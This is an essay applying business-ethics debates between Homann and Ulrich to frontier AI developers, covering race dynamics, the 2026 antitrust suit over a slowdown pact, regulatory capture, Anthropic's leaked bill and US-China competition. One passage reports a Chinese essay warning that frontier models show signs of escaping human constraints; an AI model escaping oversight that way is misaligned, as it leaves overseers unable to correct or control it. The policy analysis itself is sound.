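Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker is the best-known source of the second form of economism. *'Morality' of the market?* (Ulrich, 2008) describes how people came to believe that the market is guaranteed to reconcile conflicting interests by itself. Defenders of this view can then regard moral demands on firms as both unnecessary and harmful.

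In *Towards an Ethically-based Conception of Socio-economic Rationality* (1996), Ulrich places this guarantor in a series that begins with God in medieval thought. Economists of the absolutist period looked to the prince, whose wealth stood for the welfare of his subjects. The classical economists looked to the market, though Smith kept it within a framework of justice and moral sentiment. Neoclassical economists tried to calculate the greatest total benefit. Ulrich argues that each time, people expected something outside politics to settle conflicts that only citizens can settle.

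Ulrich finds the same habit in order ethics. In a 1992 textbook, Homann and Franz Blome-Drees wrote that entrepreneurs have a moral duty to maximise long-term profit, because under a suitable framework this serves consumers and the public best. He compares this with a newspaper article in which a spokesman for a German employers' association called doing business a "moral duty", and finds the two positions hard to tell apart.

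Both sides appeal to Max Weber. Homann starts from Weber's manufacturer, whom the market eliminates if he defies its norms. Ulrich prefers Weber's account of the Calvinist entrepreneurs who made hard work and profit into a way of life. They no longer felt competition as a constraint, because they had come to want what it required. On this reading, an executive who says that the market leaves no choice may be sincere and still be expressing a conviction rather than describing an external constraint.

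Ulrich is a little unfair here. Homann's duty to maximise profit depends on a suitable framework, and nobody thinks the rules for frontier AI were suitable when developers wrote their first safety policies. In a largely unregulated industry, Homann's theory implies the stopgap duties rather than the duty to maximise profit. The disagreement would matter more once good rules were in force. Homann would then tell a developer to obey them and compete as hard as it could, while Ulrich would want it to keep asking whether its conduct was acceptable.

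### Bargains and reasons

Ulrich gives two reasons why a rule can benefit everyone who signs it and still be unjust. First, its terms reflect the bargaining power each party started with, so a fair agreement requires a fair starting point and cannot create one. Second, most bargains burden outsiders who had no say in them.

He therefore rejects the Pareto test, the usual test economists apply to a reform. A change passes if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In practice, this lets anyone veto a change that would take away something they have, however they came to have it.

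Competition makes the veto more obstructive, because firms care about their relative position. Suppose a safety rule would raise developer A's payoff from 5 to 6 and developer B's from 1 to 4. Both gain, so the rule passes the Pareto test. But A's lead shrinks from 4 points to 2, and a firm that expects to profit from its lead may oppose the rule anyway. Ulrich thinks that nearly every effective reform shifts firms' relative positions, so reformers cannot rely on the firms' prudence.

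Ulrich's alternative comes from the discourse ethics of the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, in which a rule is legitimate if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion among equals. He credits James Buchanan with taking an important step in this direction by replacing the calculated common good with an agreement among citizens. But Buchanan's citizens consent because they benefit, so the agreement offers little to people with nothing to trade, such as the farmer in a country without an AI industry. In a discussion governed by reasons, the farmer's objection to being put in danger counts as much as anybody else's.

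Ulrich concludes from this that citizens' rights to take part in public discussion come before property rights, which in turn come before the freedom to do business as one likes. He argues that firms should disclose plans that have public consequences, involve the people affected in the decision, and account for their conduct regularly. For Ulrich, the place of morality is the critical public, and laws are legitimate to the extent that they could survive its scrutiny.

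Apel, whose philosophy Ulrich was applying, complained that the scheme rests on "downright monstrous idealisations". Ulrich answered that he offers an ideal for judging existing institutions, and that societies have to build places where people can argue without fearing for their livelihoods. This answers the charge of naivety but leaves a practical difficulty. Billions of people cannot discuss an AI safety rule, so somebody has to judge what they could have accepted, and each party will judge in its own favour. Legislatures do this job imperfectly. Ulrich's standard is easier to use for criticising a rule that ignored the people it endangered than for choosing between two rules that both took those people into account.

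### What firms owe the rules

Homann and Ulrich both want companies to work for better rules, but they differ over the motive. Homann and Blome-Drees wrote that entrepreneurs cannot help pursuing their own advantage in politics too, and that changing the framework of rules is an indirect way to succeed in business. Ulrich replies that the framework then stops being the place of morality and becomes a place where firms continue their business by political means.

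In his own account, a company has two kinds of responsibility. In its business, it should look for profitable ways of doing legitimate and useful things. As a corporate citizen, it shares responsibility for the rules, so it should question the constraints that put it in moral dilemmas and argue publicly for reforms, both alone and, especially, through its industry association. He says profit is one legitimate claim among several in business decisions, but that the firm must subordinate it entirely to the justice of the social order when debating the rules.

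That standard is demanding for a lobbyist, but it suggests a way to test what a company says about regulation. If a leading developer supports a rule that imposes the same waiting period on everyone, it gives up some speed but keeps its lead. If it supports a rule that takes effect at a capability level only its own models have reached, it also gives up part of its lead. Support for the second rule is much better evidence of the motive that Ulrich requires.

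### If everyone is selfish, who makes the rules?

In *Nur zwei wirtschaftsethische ›Theorieoptionen‹?* (2017), Ulrich raises the regress objection against any ethics of rules that tries to do without moral motives. Order ethicists expect self-interested people to behave well under good rules, but someone has to write, pass and enforce those rules. If these people are self-interested too, they need rules of their own, which somebody else must write, and so on without end.

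His 1994 essay had already divided the problem into three parts. Homann asks firms to act morally where the rules have gaps, but a manager who looks only at profit will not notice a moral gap. Even if he notices one, he has no reason to act on it unless doing so is profitable. And if politicians and lobbyists also pursue only their own advantage, nothing ensures that the resulting rules are good.

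Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview gives some support to the point about noticing, since somebody had to see the danger without a rule requiring them to look for it. The company's motives may have been commercial, though, because it would suffer if its model helped people break into banks.

The regress is less serious when a rule benefits a few firms than when its benefits are spread across many people. In the game with two developers and a fine, a good rule raised each firm's payoff from 1 to 3. Suppose that campaigning for the rule would lower a firm's payoff by 1.5 points. Either firm would still gain half a point by campaigning alone, so a selfish firm may do so, although each would prefer that the other did. Now suppose that ten million citizens would each gain 100 euros from a stricter law, and that the campaign for it costs a million euros. Together they would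 gain a billion euros, but no selfish citizen will spend a million to gain 100. A world of purely selfish people could therefore have rules, but it would tend to have those that a few firms want and lack those that benefit many people a little.

Enforcement can work without an endless series of guards. Voters can watch politicians who watch inspectors, and the inspectors' reports can inform the voters. A rule can also hold without an enforcer if each party does best by obeying it as long as the others do. But self-interest can sustain a bad arrangement in the same way, such as one in which inspectors take bribes and politicians take a share. The objection that every selfish enforcer needs another to watch them therefore doesn't prove that selfish people could never sustain rules, though it is a reason to doubt that their rules would be good.

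### Homo economicus as a test

Homann responds that he never said people are selfish. He calls his approach a "methodical economism", an assumption he adopts for analysis. Homann and Blome-Drees ask whether an institution would still work if everyone in it behaved like homo economicus, just as engineers load a bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry. They hold that economists can recommend only institutions that pass this test. Brennan and Buchanan chose the same assumption for the same purpose.

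This is a good answer to the objection that real people are kinder than the model. Ulrich himself accepts the test. A safety rule that works only if every chief executive is conscientious will eventually fail, because sooner or later one of them won't be.

The defence also weakens the regress objection, because citizens with some public spirit can now write the rules, and the test only checks that the rules still work when people have none. But this makes order ethics depend on public spirit that it does not explain and cannot replace. Ulrich still objects that the theory turns the worst case into the ideal. Once an institution can cope with selfish people, the theory treats selfishness within it as acceptable, even praiseworthy.

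Homann and Blome-Drees also accuse Ulrich of mixing up levels by making demands of single firms that belong in the rules of competition. They say he forgets that firms in a market economy have an ethical duty to maximise profit. Ulrich calls this circular, since that duty is what he disputes. Both sides have a point, because a demand may achieve nothing if a firm can meet it only by losing its business to a less scrupulous rival.

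Homann and his co-author Andreas Suchanek hold that economists can and should analyse every interaction as a dilemma like the one that traps the two developers. Ulrich summarises a 2016 review essay in which Ulf Dettmann argues that not all ethical questions fit the prisoner's dilemma, and that order ethicists never justify the moral claims they set out to implement.

Rogowski and Rechnitzer object that Homann's school rarely checks whether the social dilemmas it describes exist. They draw on a review, co-written by Rogowski, of 54 publications that described social dilemmas in health care. Seven of these cited the school, and none of the seven had investigated empirically whether the dilemma existed. Researchers who did investigate often found that the problem only partly fitted the concept of a social dilemma and that incentives were a minor part of it. Seven papers from one field are a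 small sample, but the finding is awkward because the school itself warns against recommending policies without studying the facts.

The two critics want to keep what is valuable in Homann, above all his attention to whether people can put a norm into practice and his search for solutions that benefit everyone. They propose a "coherentist" method, adapted from John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium. The researcher starts with a description of the problem, an economic theory of its causes and an ethical theory of what would be better, then revises each in light of the others until all three fit together. The prisoner's dilemma becomes one possible diagnosis. For AI, this would mean finding out, before prescribing a fine, whether developers would really be careless when a rival is careful.

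### Choosing to live under sanctions

Two well-known experiments bear on the dispute, and each partly supports both sides. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose between two groups with different rules in each of 30 rounds. Participants then received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a common pot, which benefited all members of their group equally, though contributors got back less than they put in. The round ended there for one group, while members of the other could then pay one unit to take three from somebody or to give somebody one.

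At first only about a third of the participants chose the group with sanctions. By the last round more than nine in ten had moved there, and they were contributing nearly everything they had. In the group without sanctions, contributions fell almost to nothing and the members left.

An order ethicist would hope for this result. Good intentions did not last without sanctions, and people who had seen both systems preferred the one with sanctions. The experiment also answers part of the regress objection, because nobody imposed the better system from above.

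But the sanctions worked because some members paid to punish free riders. A strictly selfish person would not have done so in the last round, when there was no future behaviour left to improve. If everyone were selfish and knew this, the threat of punishment would also fail in the round before, and so on back to the first. Indignation or a sense of fairness seems to have motivated the punishment, so the rule that made cooperation profitable for selfish members needed some who were not entirely selfish to get started.

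The setting favored cooperation more than an AI race does in one important respect. Each group kept the benefits of its own cooperation, so free riders in the other group got none of them and had a reason to switch groups. In an AI race, a careless developer benefits from its rivals' caution without joining them, and the danger it creates spreads beyond its own group.

### A fine that made things worse

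In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Some parents collected their children after the 4 p.m. deadline, so a teacher had to stay late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under three dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

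At the centres with the fine, the number of late parents rose over the following weeks and settled at roughly twice its earlier level. It did not rise at the other centres. The six centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late as often as they had under the fine.

One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. The same thing could happen to a developer. Suppose it would gain 1 point from carelessness but lose 1.1 to shame, so it takes care. A regulator then introduces an expected fine of 0.8. If managers come to regard the fine as a fee, and the loss from shame drops to 0.1, the firm becomes careless because the total loss of 0.9 is now less than the gain.

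Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that depends less on morality, which is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late and learned from the small fine that the consequences would be minor. A regulator that announces a token penalty for skipping safety tests may teach firms the same thing.

The study does not show that fines fail in general. Ten shekels was less than the price of an hour's babysitting, and a fine of several hundred would surely have brought most parents in on time. Order ethicists can rightly say that the rule was badly designed, since it would have failed the homo economicus test. But the test would not have predicted that lateness would double, or that it would stay high after the fine was removed. Predicting that requires knowing what motivated people before the rule. A sensible designer would therefore ask both whether a rule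 works on selfish people and whether it will make others more selfish.

### A developer that says it cannot stop alone

On Ulrich's analysis, the "cannot" in Anthropic's case against pausing alone depends on the company's aim of remaining at the frontier. Anthropic can stop, and it has already postponed the training of one model, but it cannot stop for long and also remain at the frontier. It owes a justification of that aim to the people its models may endanger.

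Anthropic says it needs to be at the frontier to do useful safety research and to influence others, so its case for staying there is not only about money. Ulrich's criticism of profit maximisation does not apply to this argument, because a company with no interest in profit could make it, but his demand for public reasons does. The argument rests on factual claims about what rivals would do and how much good the company does by staying, and a developer is a poor judge of whether it is indispensable. Ulrich would presumably welcome Anthropic's self-imposed duty to publish its reasoning, but would also want outsiders to have a say before the decision.

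The reasonable-sacrifice test then has to be applied to particular measures, because "stopping" can mean anything from a few weeks' delay to leaving the industry. A six-week delay does little harm to a leading developer, and it seems reasonable for the public to expect one whenever the safeguards are not ready. Even leaving the industry might be a reasonable thing to ask if it would substantially cut the risk of a disaster. But if rivals would take the company's place within a month and the risk would stay the same, the sacrifice would make nobody safer.

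Even in that case, Ulrich can still say that a firm must not itself expose people to a serious danger they have not accepted, whatever others would do. Homann allowed his bidder to build the dirty plant in Brazil because a competitor would have built it anyway, while Ulrich's principles point towards refusing the contract. People who think a company answers above all for its own acts will side with Ulrich, while those who care only about how much danger the public ends up in will side with Homann, provided that the rival really exists and is about to do the same thing.

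## Objections to industry-wide rules: cartels, capture and rival states

Homann and Ulrich both want binding rules for everyone in the market, but some people who agree that a firm can't stay careful on its own still distrust such rules. Competition lawyers have spent more than a century stopping rivals from agreeing to compete less. Economists who study lobbying expect the largest firms to shape any rule in their own favour. A US law also does not bind a developer in China.

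### The subscribers' suit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei proposed that frontier developers slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they want to represent every other paying subscriber in the United States. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the main rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they seek an injunction and triple damages, and do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

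The plaintiffs emphasize a request by Amodei, who had written that the US government should mediate safety talks among the companies or at least enable them, for which it would need to "issue a narrow waiver". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting work. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 15 September that it was already working with its two main competitors. Stan adds that it had been doing so for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

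They have no internal documents, and say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". This may be a weakness, because four executives who all say the industry should slow down have not yet agreed how much, from when, or who would check. The weeks of joint work are better evidence of an agreement, though they do not show what the companies agreed to do.

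The worry behind this suit is reasonable whatever its outcome, because governments deliberately keep sellers in a prisoner's dilemma, as Homann himself noted. Suppose two developers each spend 10 points a year on improving their models, because customers would leave whichever spent less. If both cut their spending to 6, each saves 4 points and neither loses a customer. They would want this cut just as much whether the last 4 points had funded dangerous haste or useful improvements. An agreement to spend 2 more points on testing is less suspicious, because it raises both developers' costs.

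Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to private agreements, which they call a "shortcut". They do not object if each company decides by itself to slow down, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or even for an exemption. Homann, who also ruled out cartels, would agree with much of this.

But Homann's advice to take a first step that gives up little and see whether rivals follow is harder to reconcile with the suit. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators on the day Amodei made it. Homann would call this a successful first step, while a plaintiff's lawyer could call it an offer and an acceptance. Commitments that depend on what competitors do are especially open to this reading,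 because people often make agreements by promising to do something if the other side does it too.

### When competitors may set a standard

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American judges condemn some agreements, such as plain price-fixing, without asking about their benefits. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. An agreement to use a common safety test for AI models could well be lawful under this rule. Buyers who cannot judge a model's safety themselves can compare products more easily if all of them have undergone the same test, and an unknown developer can win buyers' trust by doing well in it.

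Safety alone is a much weaker defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because it feared that low bids would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, which is close to Briefs's argument about marginal morality. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that anyone who thought competition too dangerous in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exemption. AI companies are therefore safest in court when a standard helps their customers, and in a weaker position when it protects people who will never buy the product, although those people are a large part of the reason for slowing down.

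Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition and expressly mentions agreements to limit technical development. An agreement can still be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a technical standard will normally cause no problem if anyone may take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, everyone has access to the standard on fair terms, and compliance is voluntary.

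A voluntary AI safety standard is the easiest kind to defend, but in a prisoner's dilemma each firm does better by ignoring it. It would help more in an assurance game, where a developer mainly needs to know what its rivals mean by "careful" and whether they act accordingly.

A case about diesel cars shows why the European Commission is strict. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Some of what the three companies agreed at their regular technical meetings was lawful, such as a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Engineers from rival AI companies who meet to discuss safeguards could also go from useful cooperation to agreeing that none of them needs to do more.

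Constantin points out that no authority in Europe grants the kind of waiver Amodei wants. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the four conditions, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. An American waiver would not bind the Commission, so companies that sell their models in both places would need to satisfy both American and European rules.

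### Exemption, guidance or law

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. One said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standard-setting organisation could handle such agreements under existing law.

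One expert criticised the idea that existing law already suffices. In this expert's reading, the engineers' case arguably prevents authorities from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety. The expert also feared that if authorities did so once, people would ask them to accept less competition for every other social goal. The expert preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily when the technology changes. One panellist said that the leading developers had already shown that they lack the incentives to prevent serious harm, so legislators should regulate them in advance instead of leaving safety to cooperation.

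Several panellists recommended business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are revising their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, last issued in 2000 according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). But a favourable letter doesn't stop customers from suing, as these subscribers did within a week.

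Only Congress could reliably remove that risk. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, before the companies' declarations made the question more important. Opposition has since emerged. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

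FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are consistent, though, just as a hockey player could want a league rule requiring helmets and also want the players to agree to wear them until the league acted. Ferguson's suspicion would be justified if the companies got the exemption and then lost interest in the law, since they would save money from a slower race without being supervised. Congress could guard against this by keeping any exemption short, limiting it to particular subjects such as test methods, and requiring the companies to publish their agreements.

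The cartel objection is much stronger against a private pact on speed than against a statute. If Congress imposes the same waiting period on every developer, the companies don't need an agreement with each other. American courts generally protect companies that lobby for a law together, even if the law would hurt their competitors. Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a speed limit that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves, and they may ask for one that suits them.

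### Who writes the rule

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake will pay for lobbyists and experts, while citizens with little at stake will not read the draft rules. Regulators also depend on the firms for information, because the firms know the product best.

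Suppose a safety rule costs every developer 20 million dollars a year. That is 0.1 per cent of sales for a company that sells 20 billion dollars' worth a year, but half of sales for a newcomer that sells 40 million. If the cost drives out the newcomer, and the newcomer would have taken 1 per cent of the large company's sales, the large company keeps 200 million dollars in sales by spending 20 million. It could therefore support the rule even if the rule made nobody safer.

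Critics have made this charge against Amodei in particular. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* claims in its subtitle that his doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that competition drives companies towards recklessness but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race whose pace it wants to govern. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic.

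A warning can be correct even when it benefits the people who give it. The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors' shops. Legislators should examine such a law more carefully if they learn that bootleggers support it, but that support doesn't show whether Sunday drinking is harmful.

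The objection that rules keep out newcomers is also weaker at the frontier than in most industries. Training one of the most capable models already costs so much that a safety test adds little to the cost of entry. A rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing power would not affect small firms. The objection would be stronger if legislators applied the same duties to all firms.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, makes the simpler complaint that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a good answer to Sacks, but it doesn't answer Stigler, who would expect an industry to thrive under regulation that protects it from new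 competitors.

Stigler's theory does not favour leaving AI unregulated either. Companies that can get the rules they want can also block the rules they don't want, and blocking a bill usually takes less work than passing one. Capture can also weaken a rule. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can back them with serious penalties. A law that put evaluators in every company but gave nobody the power to act on their reports would look strict but change little.

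### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill required no licence for the evaluators who check a company's models, let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and overrode some state laws.

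The lack of a licence matters most if developers can choose and pay their own evaluators, because they will be tempted to choose lenient ones. A licence that the government can withdraw gives an evaluator a reason to be strict. But licensing also gives the government power over who may criticise a company, and a slow licensing office could leave too few evaluators.

The court test seems the most serious of the three points. If a government's results were as ambiguous as those of Anthropic's own tests of biological knowledge, it could not prove an imminent catastrophe and would have to let the model through. The test can be defended as protection against officials who would block a model because they dislike the company that made it, but a court could also stop them under a lower standard, such as whether the government had reasonable grounds for concern.

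Order ethicists would normally prefer one national rule to fifty different state laws, but the effect depends on how strict the national rule is. Suppose California's requirements rate 6 on some scale of strictness, other states have none, and a federal law rated 4 replaces state laws. A developer that sells in California and trains one model for the whole country already has to meet the 6, so the federal law would lower the standard in every state, even though it adds a legal requirement in the states that had none.

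Anthropic answered that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. This may be true, since early drafts often contain mistakes, but the wording favoured the company and became public because somebody leaked the draft. The episode supports Ulrich's demand that firms argue for reforms in public. Drafting a bill is also the kind of political work Homann asked for, though he assumed the new rules would be better than the existing ones.

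By November Amodei was proposing a law that would include outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The speed limits would bind Anthropic at least as tightly as its rivals, so they are hard to explain as capture. But the limits are still an outline, and the text a company's lobbyists give to legislators is better evidence of what the company wants than an essay by its chief executive.

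### A rule that stops at the border

Some people think American rules are futile as long as China is free to race, because a fine that applies to only one of two developers leaves that developer worse off than no rule at all. They can add that a careless Chinese system might harm Americans too, and that the rule would take influence over the technology away from the people who worry most about its dangers. Amodei accepts part of this argument and rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

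Others reply that a developer with a large lead can slow down without being overtaken. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, a training run that occupied Colossus 2 for a month would take about 14 months at Horinger. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

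This comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese developers can spread their work over several data centres. A gap in computing power also doesn't translate directly into a gap in capability. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, a much smaller gap than the 7 per cent figure suggests. The estimate is better evidence that China would find it hard to overtake quickly than that it is far behind now.

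How much delay a lead allows depends on what a rule holds up. Suppose, to use invented figures, that American developers are six months ahead and produce two generations of models a year, and that Chinese developers advance as fast as the Americans would have without a rule.

| Rule for American developers only | Lead lost | When the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 60 days before releasing a model to the public, while research continues | None in research; 2 months, once, in public releases | Never |
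| Wait 60 days before a model may help build the next, with research at a standstill meanwhile | 4 months a year | After 18 months |
| The same wait, with older models keeping research at three quarters of its normal speed | 1 month a year | After 6 years |

A delay before release, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, loses little ground to rival states because it does not accumulate. Delays in research do accumulate, since each generation of models starts later than it would have, but the loss is small if older models can do most of the work in the meantime. The futility argument therefore has considerable force against a long halt to research by American companies alone, but very little against testing before release.

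Chinese developers also might not keep up the full pace if American developers slowed down. If they learn partly by studying American models, slower American progress would slow them too. Export controls on chips also slow them, which helps explain why Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking an agreement with China.

A rule can also be useful after it has narrowed the leader's advantage. While the most capable models are American, a rule for a handful of American companies covers the systems most likely to cause a new kind of disaster. Once Chinese models catch up, it covers only some of those systems, but each careful developer still removes its own share of the danger. The rule would shift the lead without making anyone safer if it delayed the American companies by more time than they were ahead and the new leader was careless enough to offset their precautions.

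In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. The answers affect how much safety a country should give up to keep its lead. If being two months behind for a year would do a country little harm, it can accept rules that it could not accept if the race were winner-take-all.

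### Would China accept a rule?

Chinese officials say that they intend to regulate AI, not that they will race without rules. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). In the same month *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

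China could make these statements while still racing as hard as its chips allow, just as a company can race while saying it wants better rules. Product life-cycle standards also need not slow research. Still, the *Qiushi* essay makes it harder to claim that nobody in Beijing sees the danger, and if the two countries are in an assurance game, each will be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be too. A modest place to start is the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House took steps in September to set up with China.

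An agreement on pace is much harder. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. In Buchanan's terms, the threat makes having no agreement worse for China. If China expects 3 points from racing and 2 from an agreement that keeps it in second place, it will refuse the agreement, but it will sign if throttling would cut the value of racing to 1.

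Under Buchanan's model, such a pact might not last, because China would want new terms once it could make its own chips and the threat no longer worked. The United States could offer terms that let China catch up in some respects, but it would then give up part of the lead that allows it to keep its own rules.

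## Whether one developer's restraint survives: models and experiments

The case for industry-wide rules rests largely on the claim that a developer who is careful alone will fall behind and so will not stay careful. Economists and philosophers have examined this claim with formal models of the AI race, and researchers have paid people to play a simple version of the race. Some of the models support the claim and others do not, mostly because they make different assumptions about the winner's prize, whether one firm's caution makes everyone safer, and how quickly firms can see and respond to what their rivals do.

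### The first model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first well-known formal model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. As restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every team's payoff is zero. The model includes enmity, which is how much a team loses when another team wins safely. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

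Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.3. If enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 and still win. If it chose 0.4, the other team could win with a level just under 0.1, and would, because a small chance of a safe victory is better than none. If enmity is 0.5, the other team has less reason to gamble, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the chance of a disaster from 70 to 40 per cent.

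*Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1. If two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both choose full safety, because a small cut in safety would lose them more than they gained from a better chance of winning. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety cannot exceed its lead, and the chance of a disaster averages about 42 per cent. With four teams that know no one's capability, each has only a one in four chance of winning and so has less to lose by cutting safety. All four choose a safety level of one half.

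These teams choose once and at the same time, so they cannot respond when a rival slows down. They can use information only to work out how little safety they can get away with. In later models they can respond to rivals, and information then usually makes restraint easier.

### Payoffs, penalties and rewards

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, is less mathematical. It argues that a developer is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to cooperate, gains a lot from joint caution, loses little by being careful alone, gains little by exploiting a careful rival, and expects joint carelessness to go badly. The first factor is the probability *q* in the games with two developers, and the other four are the entries in the payoff table. In the assurance game, for example, a developer needed to be two-thirds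 sure of its rival before it would be careful. If being careful alone earned it 0.5 points instead of 0, even odds would be enough. A government could therefore encourage caution by reducing a careful firm's losses, perhaps by buying from it, as well as by fining careless firms.

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts proposed studying such incentives with evolutionary game theory, which assumes that developers copy whatever strategy has been succeeding. They distinguished penalties that competitors impose on one another, such as refusing to share knowledge, from penalties that an institution imposes. Drawing on earlier models and experiments, they suggested that a penalty must grow with the offence and hurt the offender much more than it hurts the punisher.

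*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, shows that penalties can also do harm. In its model, an unsafe developer works faster but risks losing what it wins. Suppose it works 1.5 times as fast, and two developers compete for prizes worth 100 each, which they split if they tie. In the time that two safe developers earn 50 each, two unsafe ones earn 75 each, minus expected losses. If the risk is below one third, two unsafe developers therefore do better than two safe ones, and a penalty would only slow them down.

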